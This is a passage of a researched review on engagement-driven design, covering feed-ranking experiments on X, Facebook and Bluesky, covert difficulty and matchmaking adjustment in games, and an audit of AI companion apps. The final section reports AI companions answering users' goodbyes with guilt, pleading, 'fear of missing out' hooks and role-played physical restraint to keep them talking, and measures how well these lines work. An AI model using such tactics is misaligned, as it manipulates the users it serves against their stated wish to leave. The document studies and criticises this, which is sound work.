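All of these differences are statistically significant, but calm and excitement did not change. On the slider, 25 meant "a little" angry, so 5 points is a fifth of the way from no anger to "a little."

In the first experiment, the yellow box appeared after a hostile post in the control group's feed, and where that post would have been in the other group's feed. In the second, it appeared just after the inserted post. The anger scores therefore mostly compare how people felt just after a hostile post with how they felt just after some other post. That would explain why adding a few hostile posts changed anger as much as removing nearly all of them.

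After the experiment, participants rated how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media in the past week, from "never" to "all the time". The answers did not differ significantly between groups, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the emotional effects were probably short-lived. But the question covered the same week in which the feeds had changed, so if participants had been noticeably less angry for most of their time on X, some should have said so. The difference may have been confined to the moments after a hostile post, or the five answer options may have been too coarse to reveal it.

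The change in warmth lasted until the day after the experiment. It was only about 2 points out of 100 after one week, though Piccardi and colleagues liken it to three years of change in affective polarization (dislike of people who support the opposing party) in the United States. The 95% interval for the group that saw fewer hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero.

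### Does anger pay?

In the 2024 version of the paper, neither experiment significantly changed how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how much they posted, replied, liked or reposted. In the published version, however, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they reacted at slightly higher rates to the posts they did see, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes.

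The earlier result was not strong evidence that anger has no value to a platform. In the group that saw more hostile posts, people reposted 1.07% of what they viewed, against 0.52% in the control group, and even this doubling was not statistically significant. The researchers had also told participants to use X every day and emailed them daily reminders, so the number of visits was a poor guide to whether people would have come back on their own.

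The later result doesn't show that anger increases use, either. X's algorithm had ranked the hostile posts highly because it predicted that participants would react to them, so hiding any posts ranked that highly might have reduced use. To isolate the effect of hostility, the researchers would have needed another group in which the extension hid equally high-ranked posts on other subjects, such as football. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones, so politics in general may hold people's attention, whether or not it is hostile.

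Replies would be the most useful measure because X's formula weights them heavily. The 2024 version reports no significant change in replies. The data files for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* include engagement measures for visits, time, views, likes and reposts, but not replies.

### Replacing the whole ranking

Other experiments replaced the whole ranking instead of targeting hostile posts. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment, run with Meta during the 2020 American election, that gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. The political content they saw changed considerably, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably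 change. Related experiments from the same election showed users fewer reshared posts, posts from like-minded sources or political ads, and did not reduce polarization either.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out a gap in this evidence in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Meta's users had been reading algorithmic feeds for years, so the experiment could only show what happens when the algorithm is switched off. On X, about a quarter of the participants they recruited were still using the chronological feed, so they could also test switching the algorithm on. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological. The table compares participants who had to switch feeds with those who stayed on the same one.

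| | From chronological to algorithmic | From algorithmic to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | No significant change | No significant change |
| Wellbeing | No significant change | No significant change |

Switching the algorithm on changed some political opinions, but switching it off did not change them back. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people follow. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. A user who turns the algorithm off therefore still follows many of the accounts it introduced. But people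 who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

Kalra (2024), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, describes a far larger test, run with an Indian video platform similar to TikTok. For a million users, the platform replaced personalised recommendations with random posts, and four million others kept the usual feed. Kalra counted views of "toxic" posts, in this case political posts that attacked India's Muslim minority. (The users had consented only through the platform's terms of service, the arrangement that caused such trouble for Facebook in 2014.)

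In the first month, the random feed cut views of toxic posts by 27% and total time on the platform by 35%. Part of the drop in toxic views came from users seeing fewer posts overall. Users with the normal feed viewed 247 posts on average that month, and those with the random feed viewed 35 fewer, a drop of 14%. Toxic posts therefore fell by only about 15% as a share of what people saw.

Users also shared the toxic posts they did see at an 18% higher rate. Kalra explains that people who liked such posts went looking for them when the feed stopped showing them. A survey of about 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes.

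A random feed reduces hateful content, but it also takes cricket away from cricket fans and love songs from people who like them. Most of the 35% drop in time spent could have come from losing this other content rather than from seeing less hate.

### Why the results differ

Piccardi's team reduced affective polarization slightly, but the experiments with chronological feeds did not. The simplest explanation is that the feeds changed in different ways. On X in 2023, 50% of posts in the algorithmic feed were political, compared with 47% in the chronological one, so switching made little difference to how much politics people saw. A chronological feed can also still be full of angry posts if the user follows people who write them. The team's browser extension left most political posts where they were and removed nine-tenths of the most hostile ones.

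This also matters for regulation because European Union law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, and a chronological feed is an obvious way to comply.

Timing and the participants' political interests could explain some of the rest. Piccardi's participants had political feeds and took part in the weeks around an assassination attempt on Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. The extension would have had less to remove from less political feeds, or during a quieter period.

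The findings on emotion may not conflict. Gauthier and colleagues asked about life satisfaction after seven weeks, and a flash of anger at a post would hardly affect that. Even Piccardi's participants reported no difference in their emotions when they looked back over a single week. Kalra did not report emotions, so the India experiment is evidence about hateful posts and time spent, not anger.

### Feeds built from what people say they want

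A platform could also ask users what they want to see instead of deciding which posts are hostile. Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed for Twitter. It contained less anger but also fewer posts from the other political side. Nobody used the feed, so the simulation cannot show whether people would have felt calmer or stayed on Twitter as long.

Another option is to let users set the ranking by their values, which would address the mismatch that Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found on X. A language model would score how strongly each post expresses values such as tolerance, dominance or security, and each user would decide how much each value counts. For example, a user might give tolerance a weight of +1 and dominance a weight of −1. If a post about neighbours welcoming a refugee family scored 0.8 for tolerance, it would get 0.8 points. If a politician's boast about crushing opponents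 scored 0.9 for dominance, it would get −0.9.

Such a feed might not be calm. A user who cares most about security might fill it with alarming posts about crime, and endorse that choice even if the posts upset them. Value settings would give people more control, but would reduce anger only if people wanted less of it.

The usual objection to both designs is that people would choose posts they agree with and rarely encounter other views. The simulation suggests that this is a real risk, but it is less clear whether it would make people more hostile. In the 2020 election experiments, showing Facebook users fewer posts from like-minded sources did not reduce their polarization. The hostile posts that made Piccardi's participants feel colder towards the other party matched the participants' own politics. A feed of posts people agree with can therefore make them dislike their opponents more if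 those posts attack the other side, but it might not if the posts are polite. Even if such a feed made nobody angrier, it could still do harm by leaving people ignorant of what the other side thinks.

### Constructive posts and the cost to platforms

Feeds can include opposing views without including insults. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five related methods on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. Their browser extension altered Americans' desktop feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election, and they analysed data from 9,386 people. Two methods moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. The other three added or substituted posts: news from reliable sources, posts likely to interest both parties, or posts that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.

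Taken together, the five methods reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 points, partly because they cooled towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 points in Piccardi's experiment, but that figure measures only the change in warmth towards the other party.

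The method that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage had a statistically significant effect (0.042 SD), and so did adding news (0.044 SD). Promoting constructive posts alone did not, though the experiment was too small to establish which methods were better. Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing. Questions placed in the feed also showed no effects, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. The evidence that a gentler feed reduces anger therefore still comes mainly from Piccardi's one-week experiment.

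The altered feeds had little effect on how long people spent on each platform. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The researchers say they do not know why X differed. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, speculates that X had become so infuriating that its users found the altered feed a relief. If so, X could gain by making its feed less irritating. But the extension couldn't alter or record what people did on their phones, where most social media use takes place, so someone bored by the altered Facebook feed on a laptop could have switched to a phone.

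Participants also rated their experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. Most of that difference came from the added news and the posts that contradicted stereotypes. The method that demoted outrage did not significantly worsen their experience, so showing users less of what angers them may meet less resistance than showing them more of what is good for them.

An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, supports this. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues gave 2,000 users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election. The first ranked posts by engagement, the second showed them chronologically, and the third demoted toxic posts and very prolific posters and promoted constructive dialogue. After the election, people with the third feed enjoyed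 Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed.

That doesn't show how much a large company would lose by adopting such a feed. Brady's engagement feed was meant to maximise engagement but did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, so it was probably less effective than the rankings X and Facebook have refined for years. Bluesky's users also lean left, and those who moved from X to find a calmer platform may like calm feeds more than most people do.

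Several members of Stray's team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let Bluesky users choose feeds like the ones in the experiment. They don't have to persuade a large platform to give up engagement, but the people who sign up may not be those with the most hostile feeds. In Kalra's experiment, the users who had seen the most toxic posts were likely to leave when the platform stopped recommending them, and they reported spending more time on other platforms.

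## Games that adjust to the player's skill, frustration and risk of quitting

Unlike a feed, which can only choose what a person sees next, a game can also change the person's chance of winning. Many games adjust their difficulty automatically during play, which designers call dynamic difficulty adjustment. *Performance-Based Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment and Player Experience in a 2D Digital Game* (Robb and Zhang, 2022) dates the practice to at least 1981. The usual aim is to keep the player between boredom and frustration.

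Most of these systems track failures, scores and how often someone plays, rather than measuring emotion. These measures tend to vary with frustration or boredom, so the systems mostly adapt to mood implicitly.

### Choosing difficulty to maximise play

*Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a method from the games publisher Electronic Arts (EA) that adjusts difficulty with the single goal of keeping each player in the game for as long as possible. Earlier systems typically made a game easier or harder by rule of thumb when the player seemed frustrated or bored.

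The method treats a player's progress as a graph. Each point is an attempt at a level, such as the first or second try at level 5. From there the player can win and move to the next level, fail and try again, or quit. The software estimates the probability of each outcome, then sets the difficulty at each point to maximise the expected amount of play.

If nobody quits after a win, the expected number of rounds *V* still to come is:

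*V*(this level, this attempt) = 1 + *w* × *V*(next level, first attempt) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *q*) × *V*(this level, next attempt)

Here *w* is the chance of winning, which the company controls by adjusting the difficulty, and *q* is the chance that the player quits after failing.

### An invented game with three levels

Suppose a game has three levels, and the company can make any attempt easy (players win 80% of the time) or hard (40%). 10% of players quit after their first failure at a level, and half quit after each later failure at that level.

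The calculation starts from the last level. A player who has already failed there can expect 1 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 1.43 more rounds if the level stays hard, but only 1 / (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 1.11 if it becomes easy, because winning ends the game. The software therefore keeps the last level hard. A player who has just reached this level can expect 1 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 1.43 = 1.77 rounds.

At level 2, a win leads to those 1.77 rounds, so helping a player who has failed once extends play. If all later attempts are easy, the player plays (1 + 0.8 × 1.77) / 0.9 = 2.69 rounds from then on, compared with 2.44 if they are hard. The first attempt should still be hard, because that brings the total to 3.16 rounds, compared with 2.90 if it is easy. A hard first attempt followed by easy ones is also best at level 1.

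| Rule | Expected rounds | Players who finish the game |
|---|---|---|
| Always easy | 3.46 | 88% |
| Always hard | 3.92 | 36% |
| Best for total play | 4.38 | 55% |

The best rule for total play makes every first attempt hard, helps players after their first failure at levels 1 and 2, and keeps the last level hard to delay the end. Under this rule, 45% of players give up before finishing, compared with 12% when the game is always easy. Players who want to see the ending would be better off with the easy game, though those who want a challenge might not.

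The rule makes the game easier when more levels remain. In a five-level version of this game, the first level would be easy even on the first attempt, because each win leads to many more rounds. A company that keeps adding levels therefore has less reason to slow players' progress.

EA used the method in several games and reported up to 9% more engagement, with no clear effect on revenue. The 9% was the best result, so the typical gain may have been smaller. Robb and Zhang describe the evidence as preliminary results from a mobile game over four months, with engagement measured by total time spent playing.

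Players might not know about these adjustments. Electronic Arts' patent application *Realtime Dynamic Modification and Optimization of Gameplay Parameters* (2018) describes adjusting difficulty by processes that "may not be detectable" by users. The company's patent of the same title bases the adjustment on a prediction of how long the person will play. Carroll and colleagues identify covertness as one of the four ingredients in definitions of manipulation. Developers have an innocent reason to hide the adjustment, since a win might feel hollow to a player who knows that the game allowed it, but players can't object to an adjustment they don't know about.

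### Easier puzzles for people who were playing less

EA's result does not settle whether a company can earn more by making a game easier. Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025) analysed a large experiment on this question in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*. A mobile games company ran the experiment on a free puzzle game similar to Candy Crush, in which players match coloured pieces to complete levels.

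The company makes money from adverts and by selling coins. Players can spend coins on extra lives, on "extras" that make a level easier, or on passing a "gate". Gates appear every 20 levels from level 40 onwards, and players who don't spend coins to pass one must wait five days.

The experiment covered about 330,000 people who had passed level 20 but had played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week. The software placed more matching pieces next to each other for a randomly chosen half of them. The less someone had played, the easier their game became. People who had played fewer than five rounds that week were twice as likely as usual to find matching colours side by side.

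The table gives results for the first day, from Ascarza, Netzer and Runge's 2023 working paper.

| | Usual difficulty | Easier game |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a round | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds played per person | 5.57 | 6.81 |
| People who played again the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Rounds in which the player used extras | 2.29% | 2.04% |
| Rounds in which the player spent real money, per 1,000 people | 5.7 | 6.9 |

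People used fewer extras per round when the game was easier, but they played so many more rounds that total purchases rose even on the first day, contrary to the company's expectations. After a month, people with the easier game had averaged about one more day of play and ten more rounds, an increase of roughly 20%.

The gates also contributed, because people who had the easier game were slightly more likely to pay when they reached one. They made real-money purchases in 0.124% of rounds, compared with 0.105% for the other players. Ascarza and colleagues think that progress makes people more eager to continue. If so, the company profits by letting players build momentum and then charging them to keep it.

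By the paper's estimate, the change brought in an extra $0.07 per person over 30 days, 82% of it from purchases and 18% from adverts. The estimate is rough because the company did not share its advertising revenue. The advertising rate is printed as 1.40 cents a round, but the paper's assumptions of $7 per 1,000 adverts and one advert every five rounds give 0.14 cents, which fits the total.

Columbia Business School's summary of the published study reports a much larger effect, with advertising revenue up 21% and purchase revenue up "as much as 79%". These figures are probably shares of the extra revenue mistaken for growth rates, because they add up to 100% and are close to the working paper's 18% and 82%.

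This is good evidence that frustrating players doesn't always profit game companies. Across the game's first 100 levels, players spent money more often on harder levels but were also more likely to quit there. A company that looked only at spending per round could easily have concluded that it should make the game harder. Players who had been stuck on a level for a long time played more when the game was made easier, but they brought in less extra revenue than the average player. Players who had spent money before brought in more than twice the average extra revenue.

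Netzer calls the approach a "win-win strategy". The company clearly gained, but nobody asked the players whether they enjoyed the extra rounds or were glad they had paid. The experiment also included only people who were playing little, and making the game easier for enthusiasts might bore them.

### Choosing who wins and who loses

When people play against each other, the company cannot make everyone win, but it can choose their opponents. Most matchmaking systems pair people of similar skill. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017) propose in *EOMM* to pair them in a way that minimizes the number who stop playing. The team, most of whom worked at EA, found that a player's chance of stopping for a week in one of EA's popular games varied with their last three results.

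| Last three results, latest last | Chance of stopping for a week |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6–2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Loss, win, loss | 4.6–4.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

The software uses skill ratings to predict how likely each result is for every possible pair of waiting players. It then estimates how likely each player is to quit after each result, and chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total risk of quitting.

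Suppose Anna has just lost twice and Ben has just won twice. If Anna beats Ben, their chances of quitting add up to about 2.7% + 4.9% = 7.6%. If Ben wins, they add up to 5.1% + 3.7% = 8.8%. The software would therefore favor matching Anna with someone like Ben, provided that he is the weaker player. Ben would then be likely to lose, because the combined risk of quitting is lower when he loses than when Anna does.

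Chen and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on 36.9 million real matches. It kept about 0.7% more players per round than pairing by skill did, except in the smallest pool, of 100 players, where it did slightly worse. The researchers argue that the gain would compound to 15% over 20 rounds.

That is optimistic, because the simulation drew a fresh set of players for every round. It didn't follow the players whose losses were meant to keep someone else playing, and after a few such defeats they would be at risk of quitting too. Also, only about 52% of the simulated players continued after each round, so about four in a million would reach a twentieth round.

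These systems can also disadvantage the same players repeatedly. *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* (2022) analyses a simplified game with strong and weak players who quit only after a losing streak. The best policy for the company matches strong players who are one loss away from quitting with weak players who are not yet at risk, so that the strong players win and stay. When there are many weak players, the company may also use some who are close to quitting, even though a loss could drive them away.

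Platforms can spare people these defeats by adding computer-controlled opponents to lose in their place. Using data from an online chess platform, the paper estimates that, compared with pairing by skill, the best matchmaking could raise engagement by 4–6% or allow 15% fewer such opponents. But a platform would be deceiving people if it let them think they had beaten a human.

Neither paper shows that a company uses this kind of matchmaking. Chen and colleagues mention that their method could maximise time in the game "or even spending" instead, but they describe only a simulation. Some players sued EA in 2020, alleging that it secretly adjusted difficulty in its football games. They dropped the case in 2021, and EA said that the games' Ultimate Team modes contained no such adjustment. According to the 2017 paper on difficulty, EA used adjustment in several games, but the paper concerns games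 built around levels, so it doesn't conflict with EA's statement.

### Better scores without more enjoyment

Robb and Zhang tested whether adjusting difficulty makes a game more enjoyable. They paid adults online to spend 15 minutes playing *Meteor Shower*, a simple game about catching stars and dodging meteors. In one version the meteors fell at a constant speed, and in another they got faster at every level. In the third, the software checked the player's performance every five seconds, slowing the meteors after mistakes and speeding them up otherwise.

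The analysis covered 221 people. Those who played the adaptive version had a median score of 5.05 out of 8, against 4.61 at constant speed and 3.74 with steadily rising speed. Enjoyment and flow, the state of being completely absorbed in a challenging activity, did not differ significantly between versions, although the median flow score was highest at constant speed, at 5.3 against 4.95 for the adaptive version.

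The higher scores don't show that people became more skilled, because the adaptive version slowed down whenever they made mistakes. Robb and Zhang also excluded people in the adaptive group whose meteor speeds suggested they weren't really playing. They couldn't apply the same check to the other groups, which may have inflated the adaptive group's scores in comparison. Participants earned 99 cents for finishing, so the study can't show whether adjustment would have stopped them from quitting.

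Earlier studies that Robb and Zhang review had mixed results. In one with 90 players, the 19 who considered themselves casual gamers preferred difficulty that adapted to their performance, but experienced gamers preferred a steady increase. In another, people enjoyed a memory game more when they controlled its difficulty themselves, even though they performed better when the software controlled it.

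Control over difficulty also seems to affect how much challenge players want. *Predicting Game Difficulty and Churn Without Players* (2020) cites a study in which players who could choose their opponent's rank were most motivated by moderate difficulty. When the difficulty was random, players were most motivated by the easiest games. The paper also mentions research on why frustratingly hard games can be enjoyable, so removing all frustration could make a game less enjoyable.

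### Games that sense emotion

Some designers have tried to estimate players' feelings more directly. In Valve's 2008 zombie game *Left 4 Dead*, a program called the AI Director uses events such as injuries, rather than sensors, to estimate how stressed each player is. It holds back the zombies for a while after an intense fight.

Valve's patent application *Brain-Computer Interfaces For Computing Systems* (2020) describes adjusting a game based on measurements of the player's heart, skin, eyes, muscles or brain. The game gives the player a chance to relax if their stress or arousal rises above one threshold, and becomes more exciting if it falls below another. The thresholds can depend on the player's past readings, so someone who is always tense would not get constant breaks.

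This system adapts to the player's mood by deliberately raising and lowering arousal, which many people would welcome. People buy horror games to be frightened, and a break makes the next fright more effective. But Valve's application also describes using the same readings to predict when a player is about to stop, and doesn't limit the system to horror games.

Electronic Arts' patent *Sensory-based dynamic game-state configuration* (2020) describes a program that predicts the player's emotional state from data such as heart rate, sweat, camera images or tone of voice. A second program uses that prediction to estimate how likely the player is to quit, and the game changes accordingly. It might change the "seed", the number from which it generates part of a level, and the player would be unlikely to notice. If the next reading shows that the player has moved further from the desired emotion,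 the game can undo the change.

The patent presents this as a way to increase positive feelings and reduce negative ones. It opens by saying that software developers usually want to "engage users for as long as possible", and adds that people who play for longer probably enjoy the game more.

Researchers at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea built a prototype that estimates players' emotions in real time and adjusts the difficulty to maximise their satisfaction, Analytics India Magazine reports. A company could use the same sensing to prolong play, in which case a player who was satisfied after 20 minutes and wanted to stop would count as a problem rather than a success.

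The sensors are still rare outside laboratories. Robb and Zhang expect this to change and mention early work with ordinary video cameras. Games already have logs, but Yannakakis and Melhart warn that a model trained on one game's logs may not work for another game or player.

### Patents for selling things during play

Other patents describe how a game could adjust its offers and prices. King, Delfabbro and colleagues (2019), in *Unfair play?*, searched for patents on in-game purchasing and examined 13 from four companies, nine of them from the mobile games developer Kabam. Twelve of the 13 used data about players to shape what the game offered them. The methods included:

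- sending more offers to people who play often, or who lose or quit (Activision)
- matching a novice with an expert who owns a desirable weapon, so that the novice will want to buy it (Activision)
- charging more for a bundle of items when a player seems less sensitive to cost (Kabam)
- changing the odds in a "mystery box" according to how much the buyer has spent before (Kabam)

Mystery boxes are a form of loot box, which players buy without knowing what is inside. (The European Union is planning rules on loot boxes and virtual currencies.)

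Most of these methods respond to spending and playing habits rather than feelings. The first comes closest to adapting to mood, because losing often frustrates people. An offer that arrives just after a defeat could work like the beauty adverts that Facebook allegedly showed to girls who had deleted a selfie. But the patent is not evidence that such offers increase sales, and in Shi and Marini's study, stressed shoppers were less likely than relaxed ones to click on recommendations.

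A patent doesn't show that a company has used a method, either. Activision said in 2017 that its matchmaking patent was exploratory and that it had not put the system into any game. King and colleagues describe their 13 patents as a selection of what some companies could do, not a representative picture of the industry. They also point out that companies keep many designs secret by not patenting them, so the patents could overstate some of what companies do and miss other practices entirely.

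### When easing frustration helps the player

Adapting a game sometimes has an obvious benefit for players. Robb and Zhang describe a dance game that adjusted itself so that people who wanted to play together could compete, even though some used wheelchairs and others used a dance mat.

The puzzle game is harder to judge. Its software made levels easier for people who had been playing less, but people play less for many reasons. Some may have been stuck and grateful for help, while others may have been trying to cut down. A student who stopped playing before her exams would return to find the game easier than ever, which is the opposite of what she needs if she only meant to take a short break.

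The same rule could undermine someone who has a gaming problem and is trying to stop. King and colleagues worry that purchasing systems that track players could exploit problem gamers and adolescents, but their evidence concerns how the systems are designed, not whether they harm players. The puzzle experiment did not identify problem gamers, so nobody knows whether the easier levels drew them back more strongly than other players.

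The sums in that experiment were small. About 4% of players bought anything, so if they made all the extra purchases, they spent an average of about $1.40 more each over the month. Some will have spent much more, and we can't tell from an average whether they regretted it.

The company could have found out by asking both groups a month later whether they were glad they had spent the time and money. If people with the easier game had played 20% more and were just as glad, that would support Netzer's claim that both sides win. If they regretted more of their play, the adjustment would look more like a way of overcoming their decision to stop.

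Games could also let players decide whether to accept an easier board, by offering one in a message after several failures and including a setting to turn such offers off. This would remove the secrecy and probably still help many people who were stuck. It would do less to bring back people who had stopped playing, because they would see the offer only if they opened the game.

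## AI companions that respond to a goodbye with emotional pressure

AI companions are chatbots that people use as friends or romantic partners. The companies behind them earn money from subscriptions, adverts and in-app purchases. Many users say goodbye before they leave, so a chatbot may not need to estimate when they are about to quit, as a game that tries to keep its players does. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how popular companions reply to a goodbye and whether those replies keep people talking.

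The researchers first checked how often people say goodbye to software by searching three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg". At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot online since 2008, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing app. The figure was 11.8% in an earlier study in which people talked to a companion every day for a week.

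The search found a goodbye in more than half of the longest conversations. The share may be higher there partly because the search covered whole conversations, and a long one contains more words that could match. None of the three sets of conversations came from the apps that turned out to pressure users, so we don't know how often those apps' users say goodbye.

### The audit of six apps

For the audit, GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and saved the reply. They did this 200 times on each of six apps. Two of the researchers read the 1,200 replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The shares in the table add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

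| Tactic | Example or description | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | An offer to show the user a selfie | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% |
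| Ignoring the goodbye | The conversation carries on as before | 3% |

PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5%, Chai to 13.5% and Flourish to none.

The headline figure of 37% (374 of 1,000 replies) excludes Flourish. Across all 1,200 replies, it would be 31%. The figure in the paper's closing discussion is "nearly half", which may be left over from an earlier draft.

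Some people would not call all of these replies manipulative, since a friend might ask "You're leaving already?" and mean nothing by it. Excluding replies that used the premature-exit tactic, about a quarter of goodbyes on the five apps still drew another tactic, including about one in twenty that drew an attempt to restrain the user from leaving.

The differences between apps are harder to interpret. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose characters at random from the popular ones displayed, and Character.ai advertises millions of characters created by users. If a vampire character grabs a departing user's arm, that may be because a user wrote him as jealous. The company still decides which characters to display, but the audit cannot show how much of the difference between apps is due to the apps themselves and how much to the characters sampled.

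De Freitas also has a financial interest in Flourish, the app that came out best. He advises the company behind it and holds shares in that company, according to the disclosures in Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*. A count of zero in 200 depends little on judgement, but it would be more convincing if someone without shares in the company repeated it. Flourish also encourages people to return, including through badges and rewards for using it several days in a row.

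The audit does not show that any company intended these replies. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from developers' instructions or from the way the models were trained. Training on users' approval could encourage them. Language models are also trained on plenty of fiction about clingy lovers and may imitate it. Companies could test for the problem. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour, uses a language model to check conversations for cliffhangers, guilt and other hooks. Its standard is so strict that even "Feel free to reach out anytime" counts as a hook if it isn't tied to a concrete task.

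### What people did after the reply

De Freitas and colleagues then ran three experiments on American adults. They report 3,300 participants in the abstract, but the samples they analysed add up to 3,458.

In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. The software then told them to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics, chosen at random. People could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. They received extra pay for staying, but didn't know this beforehand. The table shows averages for what they did after the reply.

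| Jessie's reply | Messages sent | Words written | Seconds spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 |

All five tactics tested significantly raised all three measures. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that all six tactics worked, but the experiment did not test the sixth, ignoring the goodbye.

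The claim that manipulative replies raise engagement "up to 14×" comes from the first column. After the line "before you go, I want to say one more thing", people sent an average of 3.60 messages, compared with 0.23 after a neutral goodbye. The increase is more than 14 times the neutral figure, mainly because that figure is so low. The line added about three messages, averaging under five words each, and 82 seconds to conversations with Jessie.

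The neutral reply also wished people "a calm and peaceful day", which ends a conversation, while all five tactics invite an answer. A friendly question such as "Bye! Any plans tonight?" might have kept people talking too. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the effect came from emotional pressure.

The second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the "one more thing" line with a neutral goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The line worked equally well after both, so it doesn't depend on much of a bond. But chats this short can't show what happens after someone has used a companion for months.

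### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the first experiment, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty or keen to continue they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. The researchers then used mediation analysis to test whether a tactic raised a feeling and whether people who felt it more strongly did more afterwards.

Curiosity explained part of the increase in messages, words and time after the "one more thing" line. Anger explained part of the increase in messages and words for every tactic, but none of the extra time, perhaps because angry people sent a quick protest and left. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain any of these increases. In the second experiment, the line raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while expected enjoyment stayed at about 57.

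This is the most direct evidence so far that agitation can increase engagement, because the researchers assigned the provocation at random, asked people about their anger and counted the same people's messages. Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter measured how angry people felt after reading tweets, but not what they did next.

People rated their feelings only after the conversation ended, so for some, anger may have been the result of arguing with Jessie rather than the cause. Anger was also not the strongest reason people kept writing. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people kept writing, 50 for each tactic. Only 4.1% of people reacted negatively to the "one more thing" line, compared with 32.6% for restraint, yet the line drew more than twice as many messages.

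Those conversations also suggest that some people stayed out of politeness. Overall, 42.8% of people replied politely, 30.5% were curious and 14.8% reacted negatively. Politeness was the most common of the three after every tactic except the "one more thing" line. One person whose arm Jessie had "grabbed" offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST". The questionnaire did not cover this motive, so "curiosity and anger, not enjoyment" is probably an incomplete explanation.

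Three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave. A company that measures engagement by counting messages would count these repeated goodbyes as engagement.

### What it costs the company

In the third experiment, 1,137 people imagined using an app from a fictional company. They read a user's goodbye and one reply to it, then gave ratings from 0 to 100. Asterisks mark ratings that were significantly higher than those for the neutral reply.

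| Reply | Wish to quit the app | Bad word of mouth | Company is liable | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 46 | 35 | 58 | 17 |
| Fear of missing out | 43 | 36 | 64 | 17 |
| Premature exit | 48 | 39 | 66* | 16 |
| Pressure to respond | 60* | 52* | 61 | 20 |
| Emotional neglect | 70* | 62* | 76* | 31* |
| Restraint | 74* | 67* | 76* | 37* |

The tactic that held people longest in the first experiment thus had no significant downside for the company, while begging or grabbing had a large one. Even a small rise in quitting could outweigh the extra time users spend chatting. Suppose a user chats for 20 minutes a day, says goodbye once a day and has a 1% chance each day of giving up the app. If restraint adds 47 seconds a day, as it did with Jessie, daily use rises by about 4%. The company would lose all of that gain if the daily chance of quitting rose to 1.04%.

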